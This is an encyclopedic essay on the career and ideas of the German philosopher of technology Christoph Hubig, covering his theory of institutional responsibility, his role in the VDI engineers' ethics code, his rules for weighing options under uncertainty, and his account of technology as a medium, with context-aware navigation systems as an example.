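# Christoph Hubig: career and work of a German philosopher of technology

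## Education and first work in Berlin, 1968–1992

Christoph Hubig (born 1952) is a German philosopher of technology. He held professorships in Berlin, Leipzig, Stuttgart and Darmstadt, and served for about three decades on committees of the Verein Deutscher Ingenieure (VDI), the Association of German Engineers. Philosophers read him mainly for his thesis that technology is a medium, a structured space that makes some actions possible and rules others out. Since the 2010s he has also written on who is responsible for what autonomous systems do, and he helped develop a method for rating AI systems against ethical values. Much of this work goes back to the question of who is responsible when an organisation acts, which he took up in West Berlin around 1980.

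The VDI is a professional body that also writes technical guidelines and has had a code of professional ethics since Hubig's time there. German engineers adopted such codes later than American engineers. Hubig (2007) explains in *Die Kunst des Möglichen II* that inspection bodies, binding design rules and strong employment law already served some of the same purposes in Europe.

One of the VDI's guidelines deals with technology assessment, which means studying and evaluating a technology's likely consequences to inform decisions about it. The guideline lists eight values: prosperity, the profitability of individual firms, functioning, safety, health, environmental quality, personal development and the quality of society. Almost nobody objects to any of these values, but Hubig points out in *Technikbewertung auf der Basis einer Institutionenethik* (1993) that they conflict. For example, just-in-time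 delivery saves a firm the cost of a warehouse by moving the stock onto public roads.

### Training and the two early books

The *Wissenschaftlicher Werdegang*, Hubig's 2020 curriculum vitae from the Technische Universität (TU) Darmstadt, states that he took a foundation course in design on the Bauhaus model in Saarbrücken from 1968 to 1970. The Bauhaus, the German design school of 1919–33, had required all its students to do basic exercises in form and material before they specialised. Hubig then studied philosophy, sociology, German studies and musicology in Saarbrücken and at TU Berlin. He received his master's degree in 1974 and his doctorate in 1976.

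Hubig next completed his habilitation, a qualification beyond the doctorate that was based on a second major thesis and was then the usual route to a German professorship. The CV dates the habilitation to 1983, while his list of publications, *Veröffentlichungen* (Hubig, 2024), dates the thesis to 1982. He probably submitted the thesis in 1982 and the university completed the procedure in 1983, but neither document confirms this. Afterwards he stood in for professors in Braunschweig and Hamburg, took further studies in mechanical engineering, and in 1986 became professor of practical philosophy (ethics, politics and the theory of action) at TU Berlin.

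Hubig's doctoral thesis appeared in 1978 as *Dialektik und Wissenschaftslogik* ("Dialectic and the Logic of Science"). The two terms in the title had stood for opposing camps in the German positivism dispute of the 1960s, in which Theodor Adorno defended a dialectical social science against Karl Popper's critical rationalism. According to its subtitle, the book uses the philosophy of language and the theory of action for its analysis, so it treats science as something people do and talk about, as well as a body of statements. Hubig moved towards ethics in an essay of the same period on the "finalisation" debate, about whether society can steer mature sciences towards its own goals. He presented the essay as groundwork for an ethics of science.

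Hubig published his habilitation thesis in 1985 as *Handlung, Identität, Verstehen* ("Action, Identity, Understanding"), with a subtitle that runs from action theory to the humanities. The German National Library files it under Hegel, ego identity and understanding as well as action theory. These topics are connected because, to understand what someone did, an interpreter has to see a movement as an action of a certain kind and attribute it to somebody. Both requirements return in Hubig's theory of institutions, where the hard part is deciding who the action should be attributed to.

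### Computers at the drawing board

Between 1984 and 1990, Hubig and the Berlin philosopher Hans Poser led a project on the heuristics of design, or how engineers find solutions when no rule will produce one. The project was part of a research group on engineering design funded by the German Research Foundation. Computer-aided design (CAD) was spreading at the time, and the philosophers asked which parts of a designer's work a computer can take over.

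Their 1988 report, written with E. Jelden, applied action theory and the philosophy of technology to computer-aided design. The next, from 1990, compared human and electronic knowledge processing in heuristics and also covered innovation. The subtitle of a long closing essay, "Algorithm and Uncertainty" (1997), concerns why the ethics of technology cannot become a technology of ethics. Hubig used the same phrase a decade later against the philosopher Armin Grunwald, who wanted to limit ethics to rational procedures for settling conflicts over risk. Hubig thought such procedures leave out the prior question of which options a technology opens or closes.

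CAD also turns up in his ethics, as one example of a technical system that its users neither simply use nor simply operate.

### Why an institution is not a large person

Hubig first set out the theory of institutional action at a 1979 Berlin conference, whose papers appeared in *Ethik institutionellen Handelns* (1982), "Ethics of Institutional Action". The thesis is in the title of his 1981 essay, *Die Unmöglichkeit der Übertragung individualistischer Handlungskonzepte auf institutionelles Handeln*, "The Impossibility of Transferring Individualist Concepts of Action to Institutional Action". He restated the argument several times, approaching it from technology in 1991 and from the theory of action in 2007, and the versions are consistent with one another.

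In *Verantwortung für die Technik* (1991), Hubig begins with the example of a hammer. Its user chooses the end, judges whether the hammer suits it, and can correct a bad stroke while working. Ordinary ethics fits this case. With a machine, the builders have already fixed the course of the action, so the operator starts a process and decides little more than whether to want the result. Even this description fails for transport networks, energy supply, databases or CAD, which set the conditions under which people can act at all. Developers, producers and users are so far apart that nobody oversees the whole, and their separate actions add up and interact to produce results that nobody wanted and nobody can trace back to their own conduct.

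Some writers concluded that engineers therefore bear no responsibility. They argued that an engineer inside such a system is like someone hammering a nail during an earthquake, who cannot tell whether he missed because he was clumsy or because the ground shook. Hubig accepts much of this description but rejects the conclusion. He also rejects the opposite demand, that engineers be moral heroes. A firm can replace an engineer who refuses, and in the well-known scandals a single engineer's warning changed nothing.

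His alternative depends on what institutions do. An individual chooses real means for a concrete end, while an institution shapes which ends and means individuals can choose. Through rewards, penalties, laws and training, it makes some ends attractive or even thinkable and others harder to pursue. Hubig reserves "organisation" for the side that supplies the means, such as staff, equipment and procedures. A company is an institution through its goals and an organisation through its laboratories and production lines.

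In the 2007 book, Hubig uses the railway as an example of an institution. Its purpose is to make travel possible. The timetable gives that purpose a concrete form, the organised system of trains and tracks is the means, and marketing adds an image of the rail traveller that people may or may not identify with. The railway offers only the conditions for possible journeys, and passengers accept or decline the offer. Hubig adds that if an institution supplied everything necessary and sufficient for an actual action, institutional and individual action would no longer differ.

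The ordinary concept of action does not apply to institutions, because an institution's "end" is a range of ends for other people. But people must still act for institutions, so Hubig distinguishes the general pattern of an action from the particular event that carries it out. The two can belong to different subjects, as when one person commissions what another performs. Under a "strong mandate", a person represents the institution, and that person's act, such as signing a contract, counts directly as the institution's own. Under a "weak mandate", people fill roles that the institution has defined, as a police officer or a safety inspector does. These roles leave them latitude, which also allows an organisation to drift from its purpose and start serving its members.

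### A harmful product

The Ford Pinto, an American car of the 1970s, had a fuel tank that could rupture and catch fire in a rear-end collision. Hubig cites the scandal to show what goes wrong when responsibility is reduced to legal liability. A firm that has priced the expected damage has good reasons, by its own reckoning, to omit a safety improvement whenever compensation is cheaper. Hubig objects that nobody can quantify a human life, so it does not belong in that calculation.

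Suppose a carmaker is in a similar position. A designer puts the fuel tank where the specification leaves room. A test engineer reports that the tank leaks above a certain speed, which the regulations allow. An analyst uses the company's formula to compare the price of a shield with the expected cost of claims. A director then signs the release, although none of the four has decided to burn anyone.

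On Hubig's account, the director signs under a strong mandate, and the signature is the company's act. The others fill roles under weak mandates. The company is responsible above all for setting the cost target and the formula, which none of the four did in their own work and which prevented its engineers from choosing the safer tank. Dismissing the designer would leave the formula in place for the next model.

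Hubig's colleague Hans Lenk had proposed detailed schemes for dividing responsibility among individual employees. Hubig gives three reasons why these schemes are not enough on their own. First, the network of shares would be as hard to survey as the network of actions it was meant to clarify. Second, somebody would have to assign the shares, somebody else would have to authorise that person, and so on without end. Third, where harms arise from interaction, the shares do not add up to the whole. The third reason seems the strongest. The second seems weaker because courts face the same regress and still manage to assign responsibility.

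### Can only persons be responsible?

In 1993 Hubig described institutions as "as-if subjects", in reply to the objection that a company cannot literally answer for anything because it has no conscience or will of its own. He argued that institutions follow planned rules, act on preferences among values, and appear in the world through binding texts and people who hold power in their name. Critics can attack those texts and people, and members can change them. People also already condemn and defend institutions in moral terms, and firms justify themselves in the same terms in their advertising.

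The appeal to usage proves little by itself, since people also blame their cars. Hubig granted in 2007 that talk of institutions "failing" might be a case of what Wittgenstein called the bewitchment of the understanding by language. His structural argument is stronger. A company has standing rules that produce its conduct, and criticism can change those rules. If responsibility requires guilt, Hubig's use of "as-if" concedes that a company does not qualify. If it requires an addressee who can be made to justify and change a course of action, a company does qualify, and the sanction Hubig has in mind is accordingly a loss of social and economic influence.

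Other critics pressed him on different ground:

- Walther Zimmerli and Annette Kleinfeld held that only individuals are moral subjects. Hubig answers that individuals often cannot secure the conditions of their own freedom, and would be Don Quixotes if they tried alone.
- Lenk and Matthias Maring objected that the theory captures only individuals in their roles and misses corporate responsibility proper. Hubig replies that roles are one element of institutional action and do not exhaust it.
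- Antje Gimmler found nothing moral in the bare function of making action possible. For Hubig the action in question includes the free choice and justification of ends, so an institution that produces only efficient behaviour has failed at its task.

He attributes the last two criticisms to selective reading a little too quickly, because the theory does leave a gap. Hubig treats "individual" and "institutional" as two ways of looking at an event, and both may fit the same signature. That explains how a director and a company can both be responsible, but it gives a judge no way to measure each one's share.

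Employees remain responsible, however. Hubig argues in *Unternehmensethik versus Technikethik* (1994) that individuals cannot delegate their responsibility to institutions, because individual and institutional responsibility have different objects. The designer in the example is still responsible for how she fills her role, and shares responsibility for the institution itself. She can refuse to sign, or work with colleagues to get the formula changed. Hubig calls this the "detour" through institutions, and thinks it is often the only way an individual's conscience can have any effect.

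### What institutions owe

In the 1991 essay, Hubig argues that if institutions control possibilities, they must answer for possible consequences, and that their duties depend on how much anyone can know about those consequences. Where risks are limited and calculable, the people affected must be able to weigh them and have a real alternative. A majority may decide, provided that the minority can keep campaigning to reverse the decision. Where only simulations are available, the burden of proof shifts, and wide use of the technology must wait until scientists agree that it is safe. A majority decision is not enough where the conditions of human life as such are in danger. People owe obedience to democratic decisions because they have a chance of undoing them later, and nuclear waste or released genetically modified organisms may take that chance away. Hubig grants everyone a right of resistance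 as long as a well-founded suspicion of such a danger remains.

These rules are demanding. Read strictly, the one on simulations would delay many useful inventions, and Hubig also counts failures to act, such as neglecting future energy supply, as dangers. He admits that closing a dangerous source of energy may mean relying on another whose long-term burdens nobody yet knows. Weighing one good against another then expresses a dilemma, he says, but does not justify the choice.

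His practical proposals were more modest. He opposed a central office for controlling technology because he thought it would be too slow and likely to cause harm by blocking things. He wanted a technology court modelled on the courts that police cartels. It would set outer limits and hear engineers or firms whose scruples put them at a disadvantage. He also asked for public money for research that the market neglects, noting that 80 per cent of research spending, half of it public, went to 6 per cent of companies. In 1994 he added that competitors should do the early research on ethically doubtful innovations jointly, so that a cautious firm would not lose its market while checking for harm. Even so, he had conceded in 1993 that, with over 2,000 laws, regulations and instructions on environmental protection alone, calling for still more institutional responsibility looked questionable.

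Hubig joined the VDI's committee on technology and philosophy in 1990. In 1991–92, according to his CV at TU Darmstadt, he set up and ran an office for the ethics of technology and science. It served the universities of applied sciences in Baden-Württemberg, where many of the state's engineers train.

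## Leipzig, Stuttgart and the engineers' association, 1992–2010

In 1992 Hubig turned down chairs in Rostock and Cottbus and went to Leipzig as founding professor of practical philosophy. According to his CV at TU Darmstadt, he became dean of the faculty of social sciences and philosophy in 1993 and directed a new science centre at Espenhain, a lignite town south of Leipzig, until 1998. He also managed Germany's general philosophical society until 2000 and organised the German philosophy congress in Leipzig in 1996.

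In 1993/94 he led a *Funkkolleg* on technology assessment, a course broadcast nationally on public radio that listeners followed with printed study units. Hubig edited the printed course with Günter Ropohl, an engineer and philosopher of technology, and in their introduction they asked whether technology assessment can be taught at all. According to his publication list, Hubig wrote the unit on ethics with Lenk and Maring, the critics of his theory of institutions. In 1993 he also became a trustee of the Stuttgart academy for technology assessment, probably a supervisory role rather than a research post.

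Hubig moved to the University of Stuttgart in 1997 as professor of philosophy of science and technology, and was its vice-rector for structure and controlling from 2000 to 2004. While there, he wrote commissioned studies on sustainability for the Hessian environment agency and on risk management for the carmaker DaimlerChrysler, and in 2001 completed one on nuclear energy for the federal environment ministry. He also joined a Stuttgart research group on context-aware computing.

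### Offices in the VDI

According to his CV, Hubig belonged to the VDI's committee on technology and philosophy from 1990 to 1999 and to its committee on technology assessment from 1992 to 1999. He wrote about values and their conflicts for a 1999 volume in which the VDI reviewed its technology assessment guideline.

From 1997 to 2003 Hubig chaired the VDI's division "Mensch und Technik" ("People and Technology"), where philosophers and members of other disciplines worked out the association's ethics code. In 1998 he took over the committee on engineers' ethical responsibility, which prepared the code. He also led committees on the knowledge society (from 1999) and on technology and interculturality (from 2001). He edited VDI reports on both subjects, including one in 2007 with Hans Poser that has chapters on Africa and the United States. The VDI gave him its plaque of honour in 2009.

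### Guideline 3780

Hubig should be counted as an interpreter of VDI 3780, the VDI's guideline on technology assessment, rather than as an author. The VDI published it in March 1991, a year before he joined the assessment committee. He already sat on the philosophy committee and may have seen a late draft, but his CV lists a part in the ethics code and none in the guideline, and the only related items in his publication list are essays about it.

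The guideline's eight value fields conflict with one another, as in the just-in-time example, but a dispute can also arise within a single field. In volume 2 of *Die Kunst des Möglichen* ("The Art of the Possible"), Hubig describes the dispute over the Main–Danube canal. One side wanted to save the habitats along the route, while the other wanted a large waterway because ships were the least polluting way to move freight. Both sides believed they were protecting nature, so ranking environmental quality above profit would not have settled the dispute.

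Hubig proposed treating assessment as a search for "reflective equilibrium". People begin with a description of the situation, some moral intuitions and some general principles, and adjust each in light of the others until they fit together. If new experience upsets the balance, they adjust them again. The title of a 2000 essay asks whether technology assessment was moving from "top-down" evaluation to this method.

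### The engineers' code of 2002

The VDI's previous ethical statement was an engineer's confession of 1950. Hubig chaired the work on a new code and published a draft with a commentary in 2000. The executive committee adopted the final version, *Ethische Grundsätze des Ingenieurberufs* ("Ethical Principles of the Engineering Profession"), in 2002, according to the VDI's compliance guideline. Hubig was not the sole author, and the foreword credits "the VDI philosophers" and colleagues from other disciplines.

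One of the code's main demands is very close to Hubig's own philosophy. Engineers should avoid creating *Sachzwänge*, practical constraints that leave people able only to react, such as the need to keep an expensive plant running until it has paid for itself. Under the code, engineers also owe society useful inventions and should point out alternatives when a firm decides what a product should do.

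For conflicts between values, the VDI set an order of precedence:

- human needs come before any right of nature's own
- human rights come before calculations of benefit
- public welfare comes before private interests
- sufficient safety comes before functioning and profitability.

This order of priorities leaves some questions open. In the just-in-time case, it ranks uncrowded roads above one firm's saving on a warehouse, but cheaper goods may benefit the public too. It also does not specify how much safety is enough, and the code leaves the criteria to dialogue with the public.

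Under the code, engineers whose professional duties conflict should first look for a solution with their employer or client. If that fails, they should seek support from an institution, and only in an emergency consider alerting the public or refusing to continue the work. They should also help to set up bodies that can intervene earlier, especially within the VDI. This procedure applies Hubig's idea of a "detour" through institutions. The last step is its weak point because the code places labour law above professional rules, so an engineer who loses her job after going to the press must still rely on the courts.

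Hubig's CV and his 2007 book both state that FEANI, the European federation of national engineering associations, adopted the principles in 2007. The federation's later code, Engineers Europe's *Position paper on Code of Conduct* (2022), does not mention the VDI. It is based on four different principles, such as "accuracy and rigour", has no order of precedence, and leaves the details to national associations. FEANI may have endorsed the German text in 2007 without making it a European code, but Hubig is the only source for the claim. The VDI has since revised its principles, and the new preamble in *Ethische Grundsätze des Ingenieurberufs* refers to sustainability and increasingly autonomous systems.

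### Why general principles do not settle cases

Hubig developed the philosophy behind these rules between his guidebook *Technik- und Wissenschaftsethik* ("Ethics of Technology and Science", 1993) and volume 2 of *Die Kunst des Möglichen* (2007). He accepts that general principles are valid and that they are enough to condemn someone who knowingly sells a lethal product, just as parents need no special ethics of sweets. But he adopts Kant's comparison of the moral law to a compass, which helps a traveller judge a route but does not set the destination. In terms of this comparison, decisions about energy or transport concern which routes will exist at all.

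To argue against utilitarians who want to reconcile everybody's preferences, Hubig cites a paradox that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970. Two people, A and B, have access to a single copy of a scandalous novel, and either A reads it (*a*), B reads it (*b*), or nobody does (*c*). A is prudish and ranks the outcomes *c* > *a* > *b*. B would enjoy corrupting A and ranks them *a* > *b* > *c*.

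If A and B may each decide about their own reading, A's choice makes *c* better than *a*, and B's makes *b* better than *c*. But both prefer *a* to *b*, so the ranking is circular, *c* > *a* > *b* > *c*, and there is no best outcome. A utilitarian who can measure and add up satisfaction avoids the circle by overriding somebody's freedom. The paradox is therefore a problem only for those who, like Hubig, want to keep that freedom.

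Hubig spends more time on discourse ethics, the theory of Jürgen Habermas and Karl-Otto Apel. It holds that a norm is valid if everyone affected could agree to it in a free and equal discussion. Its defenders argue that anyone who joins an argument has already accepted the rules of fair discussion, and contradicts himself by rejecting them. Hubig replies that the contradiction arises only for people who recognise those rules. A party that uses elections to abolish them is acting strategically, and its behaviour is consistent.

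He also doubts that the theory can decide who takes part, since somebody has to speak for embryos and future generations and guess what they would accept. When discourse ethicists took up abortion and euthanasia, they arrived at demands such as making health care more humane. Almost any ethics would support that, and people would still disagree about what "humane" means. I think the point about strategic actors is a good objection to deriving morality from the act of arguing, but a much weaker objection to discussion as a practical way of making decisions.

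### A tent instead of a house

Hubig's alternative takes its name from René Descartes, who in 1637 gave himself a provisional morality to live by until he had rebuilt his knowledge on firm ground. Descartes set down four rules:

- Keep to the laws and customs that have proved themselves.
- When certainty is out of reach, choose the likeliest course and stick to it, as a traveller lost in a forest should keep walking in one direction.
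- Want only what is within your power.
- Keep improving your judgement.

Hubig sees the tension between the rules as a merit. Custom is a good guide until a new problem arises and someone has to choose a direction. A sense of one's own limits restrains anyone who chooses too boldly, but without the courage to choose, that modesty would become fatalism.

Descartes hoped to replace his provisional morality with a permanent one later. Hubig thinks nobody will ever establish a permanent one, so people need a good provisional morality that they can repair, adapt to new situations and get wrong without disaster. He uses "provisional" in three senses at once: such a morality is forward-looking, makes provision for trouble and is expected to need revision.

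### Option values and legacy values

To compare technologies by this standard, Hubig borrowed from environmental economics. A forest has value as timber, but people also value being able to walk in it one day, or leaving it to their grandchildren. Economists have separate names for these further values, but Hubig calls them all option values, because each is the value of keeping a possible use open.

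He reserves "legacy value" for the social conditions under which people learn to judge and choose, such as education and a stable community. The builders of the Lac de Sainte-Croix, a reservoir in France, for example, rebuilt a flooded town on the new shore with the same layout instead of scattering its inhabitants among anonymous housing estates. Hubig does not want to preserve every tradition. A dogmatic upbringing that suppresses independent judgement has no legacy value.

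Hubig uses the two values to rank choices in three steps. People should first reject "killer options", which would destroy most other options or the ability to choose among them. Among the rest, they should prefer those that preserve more. If an option value and a legacy value conflict, the legacy value takes priority, because people who can still judge can find new options, while having many options may not restore the ability to judge. Hubig had already proposed this priority in the 1995 edition of his guidebook. He admits that it only points towards a solution, since people will disagree about what counts as a legacy.

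### Dissent management

Hubig sees value in such disagreement because it shows that people have formed their own views, and because it keeps alternatives under discussion. From 1994 he wrote about "dissent management", and by 2007 he distinguished seven forms of it.

| Form | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the choice to individuals | The person who chooses also bears the risks | Labelled genetically modified food, if growing it harms nobody else |
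| Let groups decide differently | Groups face different problems and the effects stay local | Modified crops for dried-out or salty soils |
| Compensate elsewhere | Both sides share a higher aim | A large canal, with restored habitats in other places |
| Return to the underlying need | All the available options look harmful | Better buildings instead of more power plants |
| Postpone | The dangers are incalculable and the problem can wait | Sealed storage of nuclear waste |
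| Prohibit | One option would end further choice | Resistant microbes that multiply out of control |
| Compromise | Everything else has failed | A mix of energy sources |

Hubig prefers individual choice to group solutions, and group solutions to compensation, because each successive option requires larger concessions. For the same reason, he prefers returning to the underlying need to postponement, and postponement to a ban. His low opinion of compromise comes partly from the canal case, in which the parties agreed on a smaller waterway that did less damage but that large container ships could not use.

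Hubig proposes postponement in answer to the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wanted decision-makers to give priority to the worst forecast. He objects that Jonas neglects the risks of doing nothing. Hubig would wait only while serious warnings still offset the optimistic forecasts, and would reconsider if an emergency arose. By this test, manufacturers should not have replaced older coolants with CFCs, the gases that later damaged the ozone layer. The older coolants could explode or poison people, but those risks could be calculated, whereas nobody could retrieve CFCs once they had escaped. The argument does not depend on hindsight about ozone, but it also counts against a great many other emissions.

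People can negotiate over individual choice, group solutions, compensation or a compromise, but Hubig wants institutions to be able to impose the scheme's other forms on behalf of future generations, if necessary against present opinion. Those institutions must then guess what absent people would want, which is the problem he had criticized in discourse ethics.

### Nuclear power as a test

Hubig wrote a 2001 study for the environment ministry with Niels Gottschalk-Mazouz and Nadia Mazouz on whether the use of nuclear energy is sustainable. He returns to nuclear power in several places in the 2007 book, but does not consider it under all seven forms.

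The parties disagree about how valuable nuclear power is as an option, given climate change. Individual choice cannot resolve this, because a customer who buys nuclear electricity does not bear the risks alone. An energy mix merely postpones the decision. Hubig would instead go back to what households need, which is heat, light and mobility. Efficient buildings or systems that conduct daylight indoors can meet part of these needs with less energy.

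He is more definite about nuclear waste. He opposes sealing it away permanently, arguing that nobody has ever solved a technical problem "finally". He prefers storage sites that people can enter and repair, even at considerable expense, so that later generations can apply better methods. He also warns against banning whole lines of research, since reactors built to other technical standards might deserve a different judgement. His advice on demand, storage and research leaves open whether a government should run its existing reactors.

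### When options exclude each other

The rule "keep options open" favours *x* over *y* if *x* leaves all the possibilities that *y* would leave, and some more. In the waste case, it favours an open store, because a later generation can seal an open store but can hardly reopen a sealed one. This assumes that the institutions guarding the store survive. If they collapse, people who no longer know what it contains may lose the option of living safely nearby. Critics can object that the rule is no help when every choice closes off some option.

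Often each choice rules out something the other would allow. Building a large canal opens a freight route but destroys habitats, while leaving the valley alone keeps the habitats but gives up the route. Counting the remaining options does not help, because the total depends on how finely someone divides them, and ten kinds of ship are not obviously worth more than one wetland. Hubig's compensation would create habitats elsewhere, but the parties would first have to agree that these are an adequate substitute.

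Nuclear power raises the same problem on a larger scale. Building reactors leaves later generations with the waste, and doing without them may leave those generations with a warmer climate if other low-carbon sources fall short. Hubig can reply that he promised only "better" and "worse", not "good" and "bad", and that his procedures exist for cases like this one. That is a fair reply, but in making it he concedes the objection. His rule can exclude a catastrophic option and favour a reversible choice over an irreversible one. When both options bring irreversible losses, people still have to decide which loss matters more, using the values they disagreed about at the start.

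## Technology as a medium: the main books and the Darmstadt chair, 2002–2018

Advice to keep options open presupposes some view of where options come from. Hubig worked on that view for years before he published his ethics of technology as volume 2 of *Die Kunst des Möglichen*. In 2002 he published *Mittel* ("Means") in a series on the basic concepts of dialectics. His two key terms both appear in the title of a 2004 essay, "Technology as Means and as Medium". He gave the full account in volume 1, published in 2006. Dialectics, as he uses the word there, starts from the difference between what people expect of an action and what happens when they carry it out.

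### Means and medium

Hubig (2006) explains in *Die Kunst des Möglichen I* that no object is a means by itself. The road to the next town, for example, is a means for a driver only because she wants to reach the hospital there. Efficiency compares effort with yield, and effectiveness is fitness for a purpose, so nobody can judge either until someone names the yield or the purpose.

Ends also depend on means. A goal that people don't believe they can achieve is only a wish. The driver can decide to be at the hospital by nine because she assumes there are roads. People even look for ends to suit means they already have, as when a firm needs orders for a machine it has to pay off.

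A road network determines which routes are available before a driver chooses one. Its junctions and bridges allow some journeys and exclude others, such as driving straight across a valley. Hubig describes such a medium as a structured space of possibilities. He distinguishes its outer side, here the asphalt and bridges, from its inner side, people's idea of what they could do. Someone who has always driven round the valley may stop thinking of it as a place one could cross.

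The same object can be both a means and a medium. A house is a means of keeping out the weather and a medium for certain ways of living. A hammer is a means of driving in nails, but a child holding one may also start to see other objects in terms of whether he can hit them.

Hubig also separates two kinds of enabling. A car's anti-skid system makes steering more certain to succeed, whereas a road network makes it possible to steer towards a destination at all. He puts the suspension in the same class as the network, because without it the car would react to every bump and drivers sometimes could not hold a course. The difference matters for criticising technology, because drivers notice a bad anti-skid system on the first icy bend but may never realise that the road network has a gap.

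The sociologist Niklas Luhmann had already used the word "medium" for loosely coupled elements, which a "form" binds tightly together. Sounds are a medium for words, and words for sentences. Luhmann counted technology as form, since a machine ties causes firmly to effects. Hubig objects that Luhmann himself made the distinction depend on the observer. A car is a form to its builders but a medium to its driver, who still has to decide where it goes.

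Hubig finds the same structure in eleven fields, including perception, logic and mathematics, and he calls "medium" an absolute metaphor, meaning one that no literal term can replace. If nearly everything can count as a medium, calling technology one says very little. The thesis is more informative as a denial that technology is a neutral stock of tools for ends that people choose independently of it. Hubig also gives an account of how people find out what a medium allows.

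### Reading the traces

Nobody can see a medium as a whole. Suppose the driver expects to arrive at 8:40 and gets there at 9:10. Hubig calls such a difference between plan and result a trace. It can be a pleasant surprise as well as a failure, and it makes noticeable some property of the medium that the plan left out. He describes four levels, which for the driver would be roughly these:

1. the routes that the layout of the network allows in principle
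2. the roads as they are this morning, roadworks included
3. the late arrival
4. the incomplete picture of the network that she forms afterwards and uses to plan the next trip.

She needs an inference called abduction to get from the late arrival to the new picture. *A* stands for "the bridge is closed" and *B* for "traffic backs up to the ring road".

- Deduction: *A* → *B*, and *A*; therefore *B*.
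- Induction: *A* and *B* have occurred together; therefore, probably, *A* → *B*.
- Abduction: *B*, and *A* → *B*; therefore, perhaps, *A*.

Abduction is not logically valid, because an accident could also have caused the queue. Hubig's own example is dying forests, which either excess nitrogen or acid soil may cause. Knowing that *A* → *B*, an engineer can adopt the rule "to get *B*, bring about *A*", provided that *A* is feasible and acceptable. Uncertainty about causes makes the rule "to prevent *B*, prevent *A*" riskier, since reopening the bridge will not clear a queue that an accident would have caused anyway.

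Hubig admits that this is circular. People interpret a surprise by rules they learned from earlier surprises, and those rules may be wrong. Varied experience helps. For example, a driver who has tried several routes at several times of day has more ways to catch a mistake. Hubig therefore considers failure very important. He argues that people acquire technical competence by working against resistance, and that knowing what they can do is part of knowing who they are.

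### Nexus and the navigation system

The Stuttgart research centre Nexus worked on models of the environment for mobile "context-aware" systems, which register a user's situation and adapt to it. According to his CV at TU Darmstadt, Hubig led its subproject "Evaluation and Reflection" from 2002, and the centre's funding was extended to 2010. Volume 1 discusses such systems at length.

A simple navigation system adds information to the driver's view of the road, and she can check its arrows against the signs. A context-aware system might learn her habits, assign her to a type of user and take account of what other drivers are doing. Hubig says the motto of such systems is "do the obvious" and asks how a system can determine what is obvious. Designers rely on a stereotype of the user. Hubig points out that one standard definition of a stereotype, as the information typical of the users whom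 the stereotype fits, is circular.

Suppose the driver is late again. Hubig lists four possible causes: she used the system wrongly, it was following purposes built into it, other users affected its response, or something changed that its designers had not planned for. She cannot tell which it was, so she has lost the trace, or at least the means of interpreting it.

Success may be just as hard to interpret. If she arrives on time and is content, she may have wanted this route, or she may have got used to wanting what the system offers. Hubig makes a similar point about virtual fitting rooms, where a shop can use data it has collected about customers to choose the settings in which they see themselves. Their satisfaction may already be part of the sales design, in which case it is not quite their own experience.

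Hubig does not claim that older technology was transparent, or that people want it to be. Much of the relief technology brings comes from not having to think about it. A beaten track in the wilderness already preserves somebody else's solution to finding a route, but walkers can leave it. He contrasts spectacles with a retinal implant, whose users compared their new sight to watching television because they could not direct the focus themselves. The interface between person and device still exists, but the person can no longer change it.

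Hubig also grants that these systems help people diagnose a situation and practise without danger. His worry about lost competence is a conceptual argument, and experiments would have to show how much skill drivers lose. In 2009 he and his co-authors wrote about TANIA, a navigation aid for blind and deafblind people. Such a device filters its users' surroundings, but it may also let them take routes they could not have taken alone.

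### Parallel communication

As a remedy, Hubig proposes three levels of "parallel communication", in which people can communicate about the system alongside their use of it.

Before a system goes into service, developers and users should compare their ideas of its purpose and typical user. A driver would then know, for example, that the developers had assumed she always wants the fastest route. She could recognise a detour as unusual, and there would be fewer possible explanations for it.

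During use, the user should be able to ask what strategy the system is following and where its limits are. The system should also remind her of "exit points" at which she can stop relying on it, or suggest one when her reactions do not fit the expected pattern. Hubig wants this information given only on demand, because constant explanation would cancel the relief the system provides. He saw the beginnings of such communication in driver assistance systems, and in 2011 published an essay on parallel communication in vehicles.

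The third level is public. Users of older technology formed shared habits and learned together what worked, but each user of a personalised system has a different experience. Hubig therefore wants forums where people can compare results and decide whether to continue a practice. Drivers, for example, might discover that the system sends them all past the same school.

The public forums look like the strongest part of the proposal, because comparison with other users gives the driver evidence from outside the system. With explanations on demand, she has to suspect something before she asks, and the answer comes from the system she suspects. Exit points also depend on the system, and if it has misjudged her, it may also misjudge when she needs one.

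Hubig thinks traces are even harder to recover from "biofacts", a term the philosopher Nicole Karafyllis coined for living things that technology has caused to grow. Once they are growing, nobody can separate the technical contribution from the natural one. He recommends long-term monitoring, for instance of genetically modified crops, and a moratorium where scientists do not even know which indicators to watch.

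### Power without an agent

A medium that shapes what people can want evidently has some kind of power over them. Hubig (2015) devoted the third volume of *Die Kunst des Möglichen* to this power, under the subtitle *Macht der Technik* ("The Power of Technology"). Volume 1 had already rejected the idea, which the subtitle could suggest, that technology has aims and achieves them.

Power there means first of all enabling people to act freely, which is why they welcome it. A new motorway, for example, lets someone take a job forty kilometres away. But whatever makes some actions possible also rules out others. Once shops and clinics have moved out to the motorway, people without a car have fewer options than before, and planners face demands to widen the road. Nobody has ordered people to drive, but the motorway has become one of the practical constraints that the VDI's code tells engineers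 to avoid.

For Hubig, unplanned side effects are traces of the power of the means. This power lies in the structure, which has effects only through what people do within it. He calls technology's supposed "momentum of its own" a ghost and compares belief in it to vitalism, the theory that a special life force explains how organisms regrow their form. He is again arguing against Luhmann, who described social systems as reproducing themselves. Hubig replies that every person takes part in several systems at once, for example as a commuter, patient and taxpayer, and alters them by how she weighs their demands.

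Hubig is almost as sceptical about the opposite view, that people can design a medium as they please, because its structure is more than the sum of their intentions. He thinks changes are more likely to succeed when organisations and institutions make them, but nobody can tell in advance whether the new arrangement will be stable. This fits his earlier view that institutions are responsible for the conditions under which individuals act. That view is less helpful to someone harmed by a network that developed piecemeal, with no institution in charge of the whole.

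### Darmstadt and the dispute with Ropohl

Hubig declined an offer from the Technical University of Munich in 2007. In 2010 he moved to TU Darmstadt as professor of practical philosophy and the philosophy of scientific and technical culture. There he became a principal investigator in "Topologie der Technik", a graduate school on the relation between technology and space. He became dean of the faculty of history and social sciences in 2015. From 2012 he helped write two VDI guidelines on involving the public in large industrial and infrastructure projects. His theory implies that it is sensible to consult people while their options are still open.

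Hubig and four colleagues founded or helped to launch the *Jahrbuch Technikphilosophie*, a yearbook for the philosophy of technology. Its first volume, for 2015, had the theme "thing and system", and the publisher, Diaphanes, describes the aim as working out how the two belong together. The volume also contains Hubig's dispute with Günter Ropohl, his co-editor on the 1993/94 radio course.

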